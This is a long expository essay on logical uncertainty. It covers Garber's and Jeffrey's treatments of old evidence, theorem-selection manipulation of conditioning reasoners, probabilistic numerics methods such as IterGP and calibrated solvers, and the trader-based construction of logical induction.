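Garber proves that such credences are possible. Apart from a few special cases, for any credences strictly between 0 and 1 in the theory and in the entailment, there are infinitely many coherent ways to set the remaining credences so that discovering the entailment raises credence in the theory. He does not show that a sensible physicist must have such credences, and he leaves it to historians to check whether Einstein, Newton and Copernicus did.

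In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey looks for a reason why finding that a theory entails a fact should support the theory. The finding supports it exactly when the person thought the entailment more likely if the theory was true than if it was false. Jeffrey supposes that Newton thought this about the tides. Universal gravitation ought to explain them if it was true, and quite probably would not if it was false. Finding an entailment can also count against a theory. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light, Jeffrey would trust it less, because a theory that implies something so remote from its subject probably contradicts itself and so implies everything.

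We can break down the physicist's probabilities in the same way. A true theory cannot entail anything false, so if it gives a definite figure for Mercury's drift, that figure must be right. Her 0.6 is therefore her credence that a true theory of this sort would give a definite figure. Suppose she thinks a false one would be just as likely to give a figure, but that the figure would have only a one in six chance of matching the astronomers' measurements. Her credence that a false theory would give a matching figure is then 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1.

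Her conclusion depends heavily on that one-in-six chance. If she thought a false theory had only a one in sixty chance of matching, the same discovery would raise her credence to about 0.94. If she knew that the theory's inventor had adjusted it until it fitted Mercury, a false theory would be as likely to fit as a true one, and her credence would stay at 0.2. Garber and Eells both accept that result because they hold that a theory built to explain a fact gains no support from explaining it.

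A statistician estimating the bias of a coin also needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, but can usually calculate it. The physicist has to guess the result of a calculation before doing it. She may draw on experience with other theories, but Garber's system doesn't specify what her guess should be.

Jeffrey tried to derive the result from weaker assumptions. He assumed Garber's condition, some doubt about what the theory implies, and that learning only that the theory implies something definite, right or wrong, would not lower credence in it. He proved that finding the correct implication then raises that credence. Eells shows that the last assumption often fails. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a theory and thinks it equally likely to imply the right drift or a wrong one. If it implies a wrong one, the theory is false, so learning only that it implies one or the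 other would leave a credence of at most 0.5. Finding the right implication could still raise the credence well above 0.6, but Jeffrey's proof would not cover this case.

Eells concludes that no general argument will cover every case, because the answer depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on everything else the person believes. That seems right, but it is not a special weakness of Garber's solution, since no general rule determines how strongly ordinary evidence, such as a fingerprint, supports a theory of a crime either. Still, Garber has explained only how old evidence can support a new theory, not when it should.

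Glymour was not persuaded, for a related reason. According to Garber, he replied that what matters is the structural connection between evidence and theory, and that the change in someone's degree of belief is the least interesting part of the story. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem, which he thinks has a straightforward solution within classical Bayesian theory. Later versions by Hartmann and Fitelson and by Sprenger let a theory explain the evidence without strictly entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

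### What a small language leaves out

Garber avoids omniscience by giving the reasoner a small language. He contrasts a scientific robot, whose language would have to express all of science and mathematics, with a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences relevant to the problem. The calculator's possible worlds are all the ways of marking those sentences true or false. It applies the rules for combining them with "and", "or" and "not", but does not use their meanings.

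Eells objects that this requires both too much and too little. It requires too much because the reasoner must be certain of every tautology in the small language, meaning every combination of its sentences that is true whether the individual sentences are marked true or false. A tautology built from 300 sentences may be impossible for anyone to recognise. A table of all the ways to mark those sentences true or false would have about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. It requires too little because a claim such as "everything red is red" can enter the language as a single unanalysed sentence, which the reasoner is then free to doubt.

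The arbitrariness is worst when two arguments have the same form. The reasoner must be certain that A implies B if the language shows the structure of A and B, but may have any credence that T entails E if the language doesn't show the same structure in T and E. Eells finds it hard to see why someone who recognised the connection in one case would miss an identical one in the other.

Garber could answer that the choice of language is a modelling decision, and that a scientist should hide only the logical connections that are in doubt. But then the modeller has to specify in advance which entailments the person finds obvious, and the model doesn't explain what makes one inference easy and another hard.

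Eells thinks Hacking's axioms have the opposite fault and are far too weak. An opponent who knows no more than the bettor cannot know of an incoherence that the bettor has missed. So in effect the axioms require only that people not know they are incoherent, which is easier the less they have thought about their beliefs. Hacking and Pettigrew answer that such a person may still be at fault for not thinking, if the thinking was worth the effort. Eells would prefer to draw the line by complexity, so that a rational person must see simple logical facts but may miss complicated ones. He suggests that rationality might come in degrees, depending on where a person's line falls, but he does not offer a measure of complexity.

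In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a system that comes closer to this. A reasoner assigns probabilities over a "local algebra" built from a limited set of sentences, and the probabilities must respect whatever the reasoner can deduce using only that set. If a proof needs an intermediate step outside the set, the proof does not count, and the conclusion may have a credence below 1. Once the missing step is added, the proof counts. The difficulty of an inference therefore has some effect on credences, but it is measured by which sentences the proof uses rather than by how much work it takes to find.

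Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, whose example of a random point in a circle appeared earlier, object that neither Garber's system nor Gaifman's matches what the doubter is thinking about. Someone unsure of the sixth decimal of pi is thinking about the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and knows that the same number fixes the area of the circle and the price of a fair bet. If "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" becomes an unanalysed sentence, the system treats it no differently from a sentence about the weather. The modeller can add its connections with the area and the bet by hand, but those connections are mathematics too, and adding all of them would bring back the certainty about the digit that the system was designed to avoid.

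Updating the rest of one's credences on a new theorem also takes computation. Conditioning has to go through every combination of truth values. Two sentences have four combinations, and each further sentence doubles the number, so 30 sentences have more than a billion. There are shortcuts when most of the sentences are unrelated, but the sentences of a mathematical theory are closely related. A reasoner who has just learned a theorem may therefore need another long calculation to find out what its new credences should be. An observation creates the same work, but the standard theory assumes that the reasoner can do it without using any time or resources. That assumption is harder to justify in a theory of reasoners who can't finish their calculations.

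### Choosing which proofs to show

It matters who selects the observations people learn from. A lawyer can mislead a jury by presenting only the true statements that help one side. Someone who chooses which theorems to show a reasoner that updates by conditioning has even more power, and can push its credence in almost any undecided claim up and down at will.

Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.2 in Goldbach's conjecture, so the odds are 1 to 4. It has not calculated some remote digit of pi, and has a credence of 0.5 that the digit is odd, whether or not the conjecture is true. Someone else has calculated the digit and found that it is odd. "The digit is odd or Goldbach's conjecture is true" is therefore also a theorem. This person shows the reasoner only this theorem.

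The combined statement was certain to be true if the conjecture is true, but had a probability of only 0.5 if the conjecture is false, because it then depends on the digit. Bayes' rule therefore doubles the odds of the conjecture. Three more such statements about other digits bring the odds to 4 to 1 and the credence to 0.8. The other person can then switch to statements of the form "this digit is odd or Goldbach's conjecture is false", each of which halves the odds. After eight of those, the credence is about 0.015. Every statement was a theorem because of its digit, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

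A human mathematician would ask to see the proof and would notice that it relied only on the digit. The conditioning reasoner would also recover if it learned the digit itself, since that would exactly cancel the effect of the combined statement. But the other person can withhold the digits for as long as they like, and will never run out of theorems to build new combined statements from. If a program can compute the reasoner's credences on the assumption that the conjecture is false, those credences can't be above 0.5 for every theorem. If they were, they would be below 0.5 for every refutable sentence, and the program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. So there is always some theorem with a credence of 0.5 or less on that assumption, and a long enough search will find it. The same holds on the assumption that the conjecture is true.

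Abram Demski calls such a reasoner "trollable". He found that conditioning on a statement's provability, instead of on the statement itself, does not help. In *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) he describes Sam Eisenstat's remedy, which builds the selection of statements into the reasoner's starting credences, or prior. The reasoner imagines that sentences arrive one at a time from a random source. The source draws each sentence with some fixed probability and skips any that would contradict the earlier ones by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the probability that the sentence will eventually arrive. When someone shows it a theorem, the reasoner conditions on that theorem having been the next sentence to arrive.

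This puts lower and upper bounds on the credence. Suppose the source has at least a 1 per cent chance of drawing Goldbach's conjecture next, and at least a 1 per cent chance of drawing its denial. As long as neither contradicts what has already arrived, the credence in the conjecture must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, whatever theorems the other person picks. The credence must also converge. What the source may draw next depends only on which sentences are still consistent with those already shown, and that set can shrink but never grow. As the set approaches its limit, so does the credence. If the other person eventually shows every theorem, the order doesn't affect the limit.

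But this protection can be weak. Any source that covers infinitely many sentences must give most of them a tiny chance of being drawn. If that chance is one in 10^20 for a particular conjecture, the reasoner's credence in it is only guaranteed to stay at or above 10^-20. The other person may still be able to move the reasoner from near certainty to near disbelief and back several times before the credence settles. The prior also puts no useful limit on how long settling will take.

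## How do numerical methods measure the uncertainty left by an unfinished calculation?

Eisenstat's prior only weakly limits the credence in any one sentence. Numerical questions are easier to handle because an unfinished calculation usually gives an approximate answer, and the reasoner can ask how far off it is likely to be.

### Sampling for a digit of pi

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to their example of a random point in a circle and use it to make the sixth decimal of pi something a statistician can estimate. The statistician knows only that pi begins 3.14159. An assistant picks random points in a circle of radius √2. The target is the largest square inside the circle, with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The assistant can tell whether a point hits the target without knowing pi, by checking whether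 both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The assistant reports the hits and misses, but tells the statistician nothing about the target except that it can be drawn with ruler and compass.

The statistician now treats the proportion of hits, θ, as an ordinary unknown. She starts with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. In the example, the assistant draws 10^16 points and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them are hits. The statistician's probability that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then more than 0.999. The assistant knows that θ is 2/pi, and that 2/pi lies between about 0.636619702 and 0.636619905 if and only if the sixth decimal of pi is 2. The statistician's probability that the decimal is 2 is therefore also above 0.999.

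The figures are only an illustration. A real sample of that size would typically miss the true proportion by about 5 × 10^-9, whereas this one is right to within 10^-11. A machine that drew a billion points a second would need almost four months to finish.

I. J. Good invented the assistant and called him the Statistician's Stooge. The Stooge sees all the data but tells the statistician only what she has asked for, so that she can avoid learning too much. This breaks the usual rule of using all the evidence. If she learned that the target was the inscribed square, θ would be the constant 2/pi, and coherence would require her to be certain of its value before the first point fell. But the Stooge must know the target to score the hits, so she can stay ignorant of it, and keep her credences coherent, only because the calculation is split between two people.

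Seidenfeld and colleagues also ask how she should use what she already knows about pi when setting her credences about the substitute quantity, θ. The five decimals she knows confine 2/pi to a range about two millionths wide, but her starting credences give θ only about a two-in-a-million probability of being in that range. She could concentrate her credence there, but her only reason would be that θ equals 2/pi, and she isn't supposed to know that they are equal.

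### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that anyone who is unsure of the sixth decimal of pi is incoherent, and they try to measure how incoherent that person is. De Finetti's test can't measure this because it only separates coherent credences from incoherent ones. Someone who rounds probabilities to ten decimal places may fail it, just like someone who rounds them to two. Seidenfeld and colleagues replace the test with a ratio, which is the profit an opponent can guarantee by betting against a person's prices, divided by a measure of how large the bets are.

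Dividing the guaranteed loss by the stake shows how far a price is from the correct value. Dividing it by the most the person could lose would not, because a bet on a constant has only one possible result. The most they could lose would equal the guaranteed loss, so the ratio would be 1 for any wrong price. If a quantity has the fixed value c and a person prices it at P, their rate of incoherence is |c − P|. Someone who prices the bet on the random point at 0.63662 has a rate of about 0.00000023, a loss of 23 cents on a stake of $1 million. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that the sixth decimal of pi is 2 has a rate of 0.9.

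Suppose the statistician learns that the target is the inscribed square but keeps using Bayes' rule with the same starting credences, which are now incoherent. After n points, she prices a bet on the next point at (hits + 1)/(n + 2). By the law of large numbers, this price approaches 2/pi, so |c − P| shrinks towards zero. The gap is typically about 0.05 after 100 points and 0.005 after 10,000. Seidenfeld and colleagues generalize this result. The starting credences may be incoherent as long as they exclude no value of θ, but the probabilities of the data given each value must be coherent and must differ from one value to another.

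The statistician can't use this to decide when to stop. She can't measure how incoherent she is unless she already has the answer, because calculating |c − P| requires knowing c. The theorem also describes the long run and doesn't give the value of the next calculation, which is what Savage wanted to know.

### Treating a known curve as unknown

Random sampling is slow, and most numerical methods don't use it. Probabilistic numerics, which Hennig, Osborne and Girolami helped establish, treats the value of an integral or the solution of an equation as unknown, and the numbers computed along the way as data. The idea goes back to at least 1979, when F. M. Larkin remarked that numerical analysts and statisticians both estimate values "from incomplete information" (quoted in Sullivan, 2022, *Probability and numerics*).

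Pi equals the area under the curve 4/(1 + x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. Suppose a reasoner has calculated only that the curve's height is 4 at x = 0, 3.2 at x = 0.5 and 2 at x = 1. To estimate the area, it needs an assumption about how the curve behaves between these points. One simple choice is to model the curve as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a distance h has a mean of zero and a variance of h.

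If we know the heights at both ends of a gap, the average path of such a walk between them is a straight line. The expected area under the curve is therefore 0.5 × (4 + 3.2)/2 = 1.8 for the first half and 0.5 × (3.2 + 2)/2 = 1.3 for the second, for a total of 3.1. This is the trapezoidal rule taught in many schools. Sullivan (2018) credits the link between the rule and Brownian motion to papers that Sul'din published in 1959 and 1960.

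The walk may also deviate from the straight line, which adds a variance of h³/12 for each gap of width h. Two gaps of 0.5 give a total variance of about 0.021, so the reasoner's estimate of pi is 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Calculating more heights improves the estimate.

| Number of gaps | Estimate of pi | Standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1000 | 0.14 | 0.042 |
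| 4 | 3.1312 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 3.1399 | 0.029 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 3.14158 | 0.0029 | 0.000017 |

The estimates improve much faster than the standard deviation shrinks. Halving the width of the gaps halves the standard deviation but divides the error by about four, and with 100 gaps the standard deviation is about 170 times the actual error. Hennig (2018) describes this error estimate as under-confident. The reasoner assumes a random walk, which is jagged at every scale, so it allows for wiggles that this smooth curve doesn't have. Smoother assumptions lead to other rules. Sullivan's example is integrated Brownian motion, which leads to integration with cubic splines. These assumptions would suit this curve better, but could make the reasoner overconfident about a jagged one.

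The standard deviation also depends on how much the reasoner assumed beforehand that the curve would vary. If it had expected twice as much variation, the same calculated heights would still give an estimate of 3.1 for pi, but with a standard deviation of 0.29.

This method has a drawback similar to the Stooge's. With the random walk, the reasoner uses the curve's formula only to compute heights one at a time and ignores everything else the formula implies, including the area.

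The same approach works for differential equations, which describe how something changes from moment to moment. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* explains that solvers using this approach return the usual approximate path and a band that represents the error from calculating it in finite steps. The user can take smaller steps until the band is narrow enough.

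### Separating finite data from finite computation

Brownian motion is an example of a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole functions. The heights of the function at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the heights at two points are related. With most kernels, nearby points tend to have similar heights. Given temperatures from some weather stations, a Gaussian process can estimate the temperature anywhere else, with a standard deviation that is small near the stations and large far from them.

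The exact calculation involves solving as many equations as there are data points, and the work grows with the cube of that number, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as much computation. People with large datasets use approximations instead, and often treat the results as if they were exact.

*Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) treats the solution of those equations as another unknown. Its method, IterGP, performs a series of matrix multiplications and treats each result as an observation of the solution. If IterGP stops early, the variance of its prediction is the sum of what the paper calls "computational uncertainty" and "mathematical uncertainty". Computational uncertainty comes from stopping early, so it is logical. Mathematical uncertainty would remain even after an exact calculation. Despite its name,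 it is empirical, because it comes from having a finite amount of data.

Let V be the variance before any data, A the reduction that all the data would bring if fully processed, and B the reduction achieved so far. Then

V − B = (V − A) + (A − B).

The first bracket is the mathematical uncertainty and the second is the computational uncertainty. Suppose a quantity has a starting variance of 1, and a file contains two independent readings of it, each with an error variance of 1. Processing both readings would leave a variance of 1/3. Processing only one leaves a variance of 1/2, of which 1/3 is mathematical and 1/6 is computational, and processing the second reading would remove the computational part.

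Now suppose someone adds a third reading to the file, but the computer does no more work. The mathematical part falls to 1/4 because the file contains more information. The computational part rises to 1/4 because more of that information is unused. The total is still 1/2, because a reading does not affect it until the computer processes that reading. In a larger problem, the computational part is greatest near data that the method has not used, and small in regions without data, where there is little to compute.

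IterGP can calculate the total uncertainty with little computation, but not its two parts. Both parts contain the quantity A, which requires the full calculation that the user is trying to avoid, but A cancels when the parts are added. The user therefore learns how uncertain the prediction is, but not how much of that uncertainty more computation would remove.

Wenger and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. Each kernel defines a class of functions and a measure of their size, under which a function is larger if it varies in ways that are unlikely under the kernel. At any new point, the error is at most the size of the true function multiplied by the square root of the sum of the total variance and the measurement noise variance. No smaller limit would hold for every function in the class. But users rarely know the size of the true function, or even whether it belongs to the class,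 so they usually can't calculate the limit.

Wenger and colleagues compared IterGP with two common approximations on benchmark datasets with 5,287 to 57,247 training points. The first uses conjugate gradients, a step-by-step method for solving large systems of equations. The matching version of IterGP made identical predictions with about half the computation, because its variances required almost no extra computation, and those variances fitted held-out data nearly as well. The second approximation, SVGP, summarises the data with a small set of representative points. When both used the same points, IterGP predicted better than SVGP on every dataset but took more computing time, so the experiment does not show which is better when both have the same computing time.

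The computation IterGP needed grew with the square of the number of data points. In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) reduced this to linear growth and trained a model on 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. They also point out that the variance is guaranteed to be at least as large as the exact variance only when the kernel settings are fixed. In practice, users fit those settings to the data.

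### Getting the error bars right

A method can avoid overconfidence simply by having very wide error bars. In *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2025) report that the most common version of Wenger's approach, which uses conjugate gradients, is sometimes dramatically under-confident. They trace this to a misuse of Bayes' rule. The conjugate gradient method uses the equations to choose which calculations to do, so its choices depend on the unknown solution. The update treats those choices as fixed in advance, so it misses some of the information in the results.

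They aim instead for calibration, which means that the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. If the true answer comes from the starting distribution, about 68 per cent of a calibrated method's errors should be within one standard deviation and about 95 per cent within two. Hegde and colleagues proved that a calibrated method for solving the equations also makes the Gaussian process calibrated. They built one using Gauss-Seidel iteration, a classical method that corrects one unknown at a time. It beat the other versions when they could run only a few steps.

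*Affine Tracing* (Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2026) extended the result to almost every solver whose steps are affine, meaning that each new estimate is a linear function of the previous one plus a constant. The only other requirement is that a step starting from the true solution stays there. Suppose each step halves the distance to the true solution. If the error in the first guess has a standard deviation of 8, the error after three steps has a standard deviation of 1. The reasoner can work this out without knowing the solution, because each step halves the error whatever the solution is. With conjugate gradients, the shrinkage depends on the solution, so this argument fails.

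The fastest solvers therefore tend to be badly calibrated, and the calibrated ones have been slow. Hegde and colleagues try to get both speed and calibration from multigrid methods, which solve a coarse version of a problem and use the result to correct the detailed version. Deriving the error bars for such a method by hand takes a lot of algebra, so they wrote software that derives them from ordinary code. In a test on global air temperatures from 1 January 2026, with 36,450 training points, the multigrid method's error fell much faster than that of the conjugate gradient and Gauss-Seidel versions, although it seemed to stop improving after the first few steps. The theorem still doesn't cover conjugate gradients or their relatives, which are standard for many large problems.

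There is also some experimental evidence for other kinds of problem. *Prob-GParareal* (2025) presents a solver that works on different stretches of a differential equation in parallel, and reports that the solver's error bars remained well calibrated when it was stopped early.

Stopping early can also make error bars too narrow. For example, estimating the uncertainty in a neural network's parameters may require the inverse of a very large matrix. The Lanczos algorithm approximates the inverse by exploring a limited number of directions and assigning zero to the rest. It can miss the directions that contribute most to the inverse, since a direction in which the matrix has the value 0.01 contributes 100.

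*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) estimates the missing variance and adds it back. On a network with 11,878 parameters, small enough for the exact calculation, the corrected distribution was almost identical to the exact one. The paper also applies the method to a network with about 673,000 parameters.

### Why this doesn't extend to every theorem

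These methods need assumptions about the answer before they can measure how far their approximation is from it. Gaudlitz and Wang (2026), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorems for Bayesian probabilistic numerics*, state such assumptions for a broad class of differential equations. They consider a reasoner who starts with a Gaussian distribution over possible solutions and receives noisy information about the equation at N random points. They assume that the true solution is smooth and that the equation is stable, meaning that two functions that nearly satisfy it are close to each other.

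Under these conditions, the reasoner's credence concentrates on the true solution, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−β/(2β + d)), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smooth the solution is beyond what the equation requires. If β is 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as many points in one dimension and 11 times as many in three. Stability is needed because without it, a function could nearly satisfy the equation and still be far from the solution.

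The methods also assume that their own arithmetic is correct. The trapezoidal estimate of pi assumes that the reasoner has calculated the height of 3.2 correctly and has no doubt about the variance formula. In effect, it treats the reasoner as logically omniscient about the calculations used to measure its uncertainty about pi.

Numerical questions suit this treatment because an answer can be nearly right, and because we can learn from similar problems how quickly errors tend to shrink. After calculating only three heights, the reasoner is close to pi. Someone searching for a proof usually has no such approximate answer, because the statement is either true or false, and there may be no way to tell how much of the search is left.

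These methods also treat each calculation separately. The trapezoidal estimate of 3.1 implies a credence of 0.5 that pi is less than 3.1, even if the reasoner already knows that pi begins 3.14. Someone has to notice that both facts concern the same number and build that connection into the model. Doing this for mathematics in general would require finding the logical connections among infinitely many statements.

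Statistics can still provide evidence about some general conjectures. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* concludes that the known digits of pi, e and two other irrational numbers overwhelmingly support the hypothesis that each digit from 0 to 9 occurs equally often in each number's decimal expansion. But such an analysis treats the digits as if they were random, although a fixed rule produces them. No finite list of digits can rule out a later change in their frequencies.

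Some patterns hold in every case computed so far but fail for larger numbers. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, is too high for every x that anyone has checked. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often.

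## What probability should a statement have before it is proved or refuted?

Hacking's axioms allow someone who has not calculated a digit of pi to doubt that it is a 7, but they permit a credence of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.99. The digit has exactly one of ten possible values, so the ten credences should add up to 1. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a requirement on programs that revise their credences over time. If an efficient method can list groups of statements, with exactly one true statement in each group, the credences in each group must approach a total of 1, even long before the proofs can be found. Ten credences of 0.1 meet the requirement, but so does assigning 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the other digits, so the requirement doesn't explain why the second assignment looks unreasonable.

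### Demands that conflict

Nobody knew what a full answer would look like, so researchers listed what it should do. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these requirements in *Logical Induction*. The most relevant ones follow.

| Demand | An example of failing it |
|---|---|
| Computability | No program can calculate the credences |
| Coherence in the limit | After endless thought, a theorem still has a credence of 0.9 |
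| Approximate coherence before proof | Certainty that a program will output 0 and also that it will output 1 |
| Respect for frequencies | Near certainty, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 9 |
| Calibration | Of the claims with a credence of 0.3, 80 per cent turn out true |
| No dogmatism | A credence of 0 in a claim that the axioms do not refute |
| Learning from examples | A true general claim passes every test, but its credence never approaches 1 |
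| Resistance to exploitation | A cheap betting strategy wins without limit |
| Efficiency | A single credence takes centuries of computing |
| Direction | A decision depends on Goldbach's conjecture, but the thinking goes elsewhere |

No program can meet all of these. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013, in a report MIRI released in 2014, that learning from examples conflicts with some of the others. Their result concerns statements of two forms. Goldbach's conjecture is an example of the first, in which a finite calculation can check each case. The twin prime conjecture is an example of the second. Each case is the claim that a pair of twin primes exists beyond some given number, so a search can confirm it by finding a pair, but an unsuccessful search never refutes it.

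Suppose a program's credences converge, and they approach 1 for every true statement of Goldbach's form. Sawin and Demski showed that, under modest coherence conditions, the credences must then end up arbitrarily low for some short, true statements of the twin prime form.

A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let S be the statement that for every number m, there is a day after day m on which the program's credence in S is below 1/m. Suppose S is false. Then for some m, the credence in S is at least 1/m on every day after day m. A calculation can check this claim for each day, so the claim is a true statement of Goldbach's form, and the program's credence in it must approach 1. But the claim contradicts S, so coherence requires the credence in S to approach 0, which is impossible if it stays at or above 1/m. S must therefore be true. This means that the program's credence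 in S falls below every positive number and converges to 0, so the program ends up certain that a true statement is false.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose to give up learning from examples in this strong form. Their method's credence in a true general claim that the axioms cannot prove may stay below 1 forever. They also gave up efficiency and direction.

### Shares in mathematical statements

Logical induction is a proposed method for setting credences as if they were prices in a stock market. It consists of a supply of theorems, a list of prices and a collection of traders.

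The theorems come from a slow process that adds to a list each day, much as mathematicians might submit computer-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, a program also sets a price for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. The program has to buy or sell shares at the prices it sets.

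A trader is another program, which decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. Its running time may grow from day to day, but on day n it must not exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, so it cannot double every day. A trader can make money without interpreting the statements it trades. If a share in a statement costs 40 cents and a share in its double negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep 10 cents whether or not the statement is true.

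Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation in terms of worlds. A world marks every statement true or false in a way that respects the theorems issued so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The slow process has not yet excluded any of these worlds, though many contain mathematical errors that nobody has found. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds not yet excluded on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

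Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has never risked more than $10. By day 1,020 it has spent $510 on shares worth $1,020, and its profit keeps growing. A trader can also profit from statements that the axioms never settle. If "A or B" is a theorem, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

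A logical inductor is a program whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. This is a weaker test than the classical Dutch book argument, because a logical inductor may lose money any number of times, just as the bookmaker who sold tickets on the sealed envelope made $20 from a single theorem. It passes as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting this way forever while risking only a bounded amount.

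### A trader who sells sevens

A credence of 0.1 is preferable because any other stable price lets traders profit. Suppose that on each day n, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is 30 cents. A trader who sells a share receives 30 cents and owes $1 if the digit is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells 1,000 shares receives $300 and pays out about $100 once the bets settle, for a gain of about $200.

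Selling a share every day would be too risky, though, if the bets take a long time to settle. Suppose the slow process settles the bet from day n on day n². By day 10,000 it has settled the first 100 bets, and 9,900 are still open. The theorems issued so far may not exclude a world in which all 9,900 digits are 7s, where the trader would owe $9,900 after receiving $2,970. The possible loss on open bets is $6,930, and it grows without limit. Under the definition, this trader does not exploit the market, however likely it is to profit.

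The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proof never has more than one unsettled share in total, so its open bets can cost it at most 70 cents. An early run of 7s may cost it more, but the loss is finite because the proportion of 7s approaches one in ten. After that it gains about 20 cents per settled share, so its net worth is bounded below but not above.

Checking whether a bet has settled may take longer than an efficient trader is allowed to spend in a day, so the trader spreads the check over many days and treats the bet as open until the check finishes.

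Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price cannot stay at 30 cents or return there infinitely often. A similar argument, with a trader who buys shares, rules out prices that stay too low, so the price must approach 10 cents. But this may take a very long time. With the delay above, a trader who sells on day 10 has to wait until day 100 to sell again, then day 10,000, then day 100 million. This trader still exploits the market, because the definition of exploitation doesn't limit how long the profit can take.

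An efficient trader has enough time to calculate the nth digit of pi by day n, so the price on day n must approach $1 for 7s and zero for other digits. For its example, *Logical Induction* uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the first three are 3, 7 and 61 and the fourth is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. If no efficient method can pick out a set of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price approaches 10 cents long before anyone can calculate the digit. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi behave this way, so the theorem gives the 10-cent price only if they do.

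### What follows from the criterion

Similar traders force the prices to have many of the other properties on the list. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time, so every price must converge. Prices converge for any order in which a program might issue the theorems, so someone who chooses which theorems to show cannot push a credence up and down forever. The prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician* also prevents this.

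The limiting prices are coherent. They are $1 for theorems, $0 for refutable statements, and strictly between the two for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Demski had already found a program with coherent limits in 2012, so the more important results concern the prices before the limit.

One of these results is that prices reflect patterns in statements before the statements are proved. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but its running time grows enormously and the axioms cannot prove the pattern in general. For each n, the statement "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program would eventually prove it. The theorem guarantees that for all sufficiently large n, the price of this statement is close to $1 by day n, even if the run takes until day 2^n to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician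 G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Logical inductors are also calibrated, with a qualification. In any efficiently listed sequence of statements that the axioms can prove or refute, some may have a probability near 80 per cent on the day they come up. If there are infinitely many of these and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80 per cent.

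The qualification is needed because large groups of statements can be true or false together. Suppose the first statement depends on whether one remote digit of pi is even, the next 10 all depend on another digit, the next 100 on another, and so on. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each statement. But if a group of a billion turns out true, at least 90 per cent of all the statements so far will be true, and the next ten billion may all be false and reverse the proportion. Here the theorem only guarantees that the proportion keeps coming back to the prices.

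A logical inductor can also price statements about its own prices. Its current price for a statement approaches its expectation of the price at a chosen later date, so it does not leave a mistake it can foresee to be corrected later. Roughly speaking, its present credence in a claim, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, is at least 0.95. Conditioning likewise makes present credences equal to expected later ones, as in the Mercury example.

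Self-reference limits this trust. An example is the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the statement is true and its shares are too cheap. If the price is 90 cents, it is false and they are too expensive. The prices of such statements approach 80 cents and stay so close to it that efficient traders cannot profit from whether a price is above or below it.

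### How the prices are set

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing one, a program that goes through a list of all efficient traders and brings in one more each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy beyond its budget. It adds the copies' orders together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The third trader's $2 copy, for example, has a weight of 1/32. With these weights, the combined trader cannot lose more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the combined trader.

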